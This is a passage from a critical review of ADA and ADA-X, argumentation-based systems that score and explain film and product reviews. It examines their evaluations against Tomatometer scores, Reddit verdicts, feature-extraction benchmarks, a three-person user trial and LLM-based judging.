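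According to its demonstration paper, the 2025 version of ADA-X can use a large language model at an earlier stage to find a product's features, but it still relies on ADA to decide which features support or attack others.

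## Tests against existing ratings and with people

### Agreement with the Tomatometer score

Cocarascu and colleagues compared ADA's scores with films' Tomatometer scores and found the two comparable. Sentiment analysis performed slightly better than argument mining. They also tried three gradual semantics: DF-QuAD, its predecessor QuAD, and REB. According to Oksanen, DF-QuAD did best and REB worst.

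QuAD has a known defect that may explain why it did worse than DF-QuAD. It computes one score from the base score and the supporters, computes another from the base score and the attackers, and averages the two. If there are no attackers, it uses only the first. Adding a first attacker, even a very weak one, can therefore lower the result a lot. For the film The Post, the writing is an attacker with a strength of only 0.02. It lowers the film's score from 0.852 to 0.848 under DF-QuAD, but to 0.813 under QuAD.

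REB's last place may have more to do with missing votes. If ADA extracted a vote on the film from every critic, the film's base score would be the share of positive votes, like the Tomatometer score. But ADA divides by all the critics, so each missing vote pulls the base score towards 0.5. Suppose 90 of 100 critics like a film, and ADA extracts votes on the film from only half of them, 45 positive and 5 negative. The base score is 0.70 instead of 0.90. If the acting supports the film with a strength of 0.3, DF-QuAD raises the score to 0.79 and REB raises it to 0.74. DF-QuAD gets closer to 0.90 because it moves scores further, which would be an advantage even if the acting added no information about the film.

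Agreement with the Tomatometer shows that ADA's score is plausible but not that it is better, because any difference counts as an error by ADA. The designers call the Tomatometer "arguably over-simplified", and if they are right, a better score should sometimes disagree with it. A more useful test would take the films on which the two scores differ most and ask people to read the reviews and decide which score summarises them better.

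It is also unclear how independent the comparison is. Kampik and colleagues say that ADA merges the sentiment of individual phrases so that the film's final strength aligns with the Rotten Tomatoes score. If the designers chose settings such as the sentiment cut-off to produce this alignment, some of the agreement comes from the tuning.

The comparison is an even weaker test of the explanations. If ADA swapped the labels on the acting and the writing, every film would keep its score, but the explanations would cite good acting where critics had praised the script. Errors in the votes can also cancel out, since a favourable review misread as negative offsets an unfavourable one misread as positive. A stricter test would compare ADA's vote on the film for each critic with the Fresh or Rotten label on that critic's review, but someone would have to read the reviews to test the votes on features.

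### The same formulas on Reddit

In 2024, Oluokun and colleagues compared several semantics on a different task, predicting verdicts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each thread, the researchers built a QBAF whose root was the statement that the poster was not in the wrong. The original post supports this statement, and each comment attacks or supports the post or comment it replies to. A language model, Mistral 7B, classified the replies, and the researchers dropped any reply it labelled unrelated, along with everything below it. The system predicted that the forum would side with the poster if the root's final strength was above 0.5.

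The researchers used 658 of the dataset's 823 threads to tune the base scores and held out the other 165 for testing. In one version, every argument gets the same base score, and in the other, a comment's base score depends on how many upvotes it received. They tested DF-QuAD, QuAD, the quadratic energy model (QEM) and Ebs, which is similar to REB but has 2 in place of e.

Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (how many of the predictions in the poster's favour were right) with recall (how many of the verdicts in the poster's favour the system found). The reported precision and recall also reveal how many of the 165 verdicts each version got right:

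| Semantics | F1, fixed base scores | Correct | F1, upvotes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.819 | 134 | 0.825 | 134 |
| QEM | 0.806 | 129 | 0.816 | 132 |
| QuAD | 0.749 | 118 | 0.805 | 132 |
| Ebs | 0.737 | 113 | 0.826 | 133 |

For comparison, a system that always sided with the poster would get 79 verdicts right and have an F1 of 0.65.

With fixed base scores, DF-QuAD is the most accurate, followed by QuAD and then Ebs. This matches the order in the film study if Ebs stands in for REB. It also counts against the idea that strict monotonicity makes a semantics more accurate, because Ebs has that property and DF-QuAD doesn't.

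With upvotes, Ebs and DF-QuAD are effectively tied. Ebs has the highest F1, but it got one fewer verdict right than DF-QuAD, and its F1 is higher only because its verdicts favoured posters more often.

Setting base scores from upvotes also reveals part of the answer to the system. A thread's official verdict is the one in the top-level comment with the most upvotes, and the upvote method tends to give that comment a very high base score. A system could do well just by checking whether the most popular comment supports the post. Fixed base scores therefore test the semantics better, although comparing the two versions suggests that the choice of semantics matters less when the base scores are informative.

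A more serious problem is that the published set-up could not have produced the Ebs results. The best fixed base score for Ebs was 0.188, which also applies to the root. The root's only supporter is the original post, whose strength can't exceed 1. The formula then gives the root a strength of at most 0.30, so the system should never have sided with a poster. Yet Ebs found 73 of the 79 verdicts in the poster's favour with fixed base scores and 76 with upvotes. The code presumably differs from the description, perhaps by connecting some comments directly to the root. Until someone works out how, the Ebs results are weak evidence about REB.

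Even without this problem, the results might not carry over to ADA. A Reddit thread can have long chains of replies, and each comment is an argument. ADA's trees are at most two levels deep, and a new review adds votes but usually no new arguments.

### Finding features and opinions in product reviews

For films, ADA's designers could supply most of the features themselves. Amazon sells too many kinds of product for that, so Oksanen used BERT, a language model that can be trained further for particular tasks, to find features in the reviews.

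The method hides nouns and learns from the words around them. With the nouns hidden, a sentence praising a camera's lens looks almost the same as one praising a sweater's material, so a model that has learned from camera reviews can recognise the features of a sweater. Oksanen labelled the 200 most common nouns for each of five products: cameras, backpacks, laptops, guitars and cardigans. A program then used these labels to produce about 283,000 training examples for recognising features and 126,000 for working out which features belong under which others.

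To test the method, Oksanen built feature trees for five other products (watches, televisions, necklaces, stand mixers and video games) and compared them with WordNet, a hand-made database of relations between words, and COMeT, a model that generates common-sense facts in the style of the knowledge graph ConceptNet. Three people judged by majority vote whether each of the 137 links in the trees really connected a product or part to one of its features.

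| Method | Links found | Precision | Relative recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT method | 92 | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| WordNet | 20 | 95% | 20% | 23% |
| COMeT | 25 | 44% | 16% | 24% |

The BERT method was the most useful of the three. It found about 78 correct links, compared with 19 for WordNet and 11 for COMeT. Some of WordNet's correct links were of little use for reviews, such as the one between a television and its electron gun.

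The recall figures exaggerate the difference, though. Oksanen had no complete list of features, so she or he measured recall against the correct links that at least one of the three methods had found. The BERT method supplied most of those links, and a feature that all three missed did not lower any method's recall. COMeT's web interface also returned only five features per product, so COMeT's recall could not have reached 40% even if every answer had been right.

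The three judges did not always agree on what counts as a feature. They all gave the same answer for 71% of the links. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.417, which Oksanen describes as weak.

They also judged only the links, not the groups of synonyms, where ADA-X can make mistakes. In the tree for necklaces, it treats "pendant", "chain", "locket" and "cross" as other names for the necklace. If a buyer complains that the chain broke, ADA-X would count this against the necklace as a whole and could not tell the next buyer that chains are the problem.

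The method seems to work on unfamiliar products. In a separate experiment, Oksanen trained it on one to five kinds of product and tested it on watches. Accuracy rose with the second kind of product and then levelled off, about five percentage points below that of a model trained on watch reviews.

ADA-X also replaces ADA's sentiment classifier with a version of BERT that classifies the opinion of each feature separately, which should help with sentences that praise one thing and criticise another. Oksanen trained it on reviews of laptops and restaurants and tested it on 285 mentions of products and features in 100 Amazon reviews. It classified about 79% of the mentions correctly, compared with 47% for always answering "positive".

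That figure is probably a little optimistic, because Oksanen tested four models on these reviews and chose the one that did best. The chosen model also missed all 16 mixed opinions among the 285 cases. Oksanen presents the new method as more accurate than ADA's original one but doesn't compare the two, since all four models tested were versions of the new method.

### A trial with three people

Oksanen also tested ADA-X's two apps with only three users. Each participant looked at six wrist watches: two through the chat app ADABot, two through the graph app ADAGraph, and two through the pair of customer reviews that Amazon ranked highest. Oksanen hid the watches' names, pictures and ratings. Participants rated each watch from 1 to 7, then saw its full Amazon page and rated it again. A smaller change in rating presumably meant that the first presentation had given a more accurate picture of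 the watch. At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each presentation.

| Presentation | Average change in rating | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| ADABot | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| ADAGraph | 1.50 | 4.67 |
| Two top reviews | 1.67 | 3.00 |

The participants were most satisfied with ADABot, but it gave them the least accurate picture. In the interviews, two preferred ADABot because they found the conversation easier to read, and one preferred ADAGraph because the information was easier to access. One participant said ADABot's dialogue did not reveal enough about the product, which fits with each answer containing so little of the graph. Two felt that reading only two reviews had given them a biased view.

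The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much. There were six pairs of ratings for each presentation, and the changes add up to 11 points for ADABot, 9 for ADAGraph and 10 for the reviews. If one participant had changed one rating by two points less, ADABot would have tied with ADAGraph. The measure is also doubtful for watches. The Amazon page shows what a watch looks like, so someone could raise a rating because the watch is attractive, even if the summary of the reviews was accurate.

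The difference in satisfaction is larger, but it still comes from three people. Because of COVID-19 restrictions, they had to use the apps over a video call by telling Oksanen what to tap, which is not how people normally use a chat app. Oksanen concludes that the explanations improve the experience of browsing reviews. The trial gives some support for this, but I'd call it a pilot study.

### The 2025 version

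In 2020, Oksanen planned to compare ADA-X's scores, computed with both DF-QuAD and REB, with products' average star ratings, but the thesis reports no such comparison. ADA-X's developers demonstrated a new version in Bologna in October 2025 at ECAI, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The demonstration paper uses reviews of Amazon products and of Disneyland, and compares the new version's scores with the reviewers' ratings.

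Star ratings are a better basis for comparison than the Tomatometer in one respect, because they show how much each reviewer liked something. But a reviewer's text does not always match their stars, so a system that reads the text correctly can still disagree with the rating. If most of the products have similar ratings, a system that gives everything the same score will also look accurate, so a fair test has to include that as a baseline. The Disneyland reviews add variety, but they cover only a handful of parks, so thousands of reviews still yield only a few overall scores to compare.

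The 2025 version can find features with either BERT or a large language model, and the developers used a language model to judge the quality of the resulting feature trees. Using a model as the judge is much cheaper than paying people to check every link, so it is practical to test many more products than the five in Oksanen's thesis.

However, a language model may approve a feature because it sounds plausible. A judge that sees only the tree could accept parking, an obvious feature of a theme park, even if no visitor had mentioned it. The risk is greater when a language model also built the tree, since similar models are likely to share assumptions. The judge could then rate the language model's trees above BERT's for reasons that have little to do with the reviews.

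The usual remedy is to check a sample of the judge's decisions against people's. Oksanen's three judges disagreed on 29% of the links, so a useful check would need more people or clearer instructions about what counts as a feature. Even a perfect feature tree does not guarantee good explanations, because ADA-X still has to extract the right opinions and choose which to mention.

### Other evidence on interactive explanations

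Research on recommender systems also provides evidence on whether this kind of dialogue helps people. Hernandez-Bocanegra studied recommenders that use other people's reviews to explain their suggestions. A 2020 paper with Donkers and Ziegler examined how types of argumentative explanation affect people's perception of the recommendations. Two further papers with Ziegler looked at presentation style, interactivity, and how openly the system shows its profile of the user.

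The dissertation that brings this work together, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, reports that interactive explanations can improve users' trust in the system and their ratings of its transparency and of the explanations' quality. This is encouraging for ADABot because it includes explanations offered through menus.

The recommenders, though, suggest something to a particular person, who may want to know why it was chosen for them, while ADA gives everyone the same score and explains what critics thought. People might therefore value a conversation more with a recommender than with ADA.

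These results also measure users' opinions of a system, and users can find a system transparent without understanding it. Their trust is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy. A test of understanding could ask ADA's users what share of critics disliked the writing in The Post, or how the film's score would change if the writing were better, and compare their answers with the graph.
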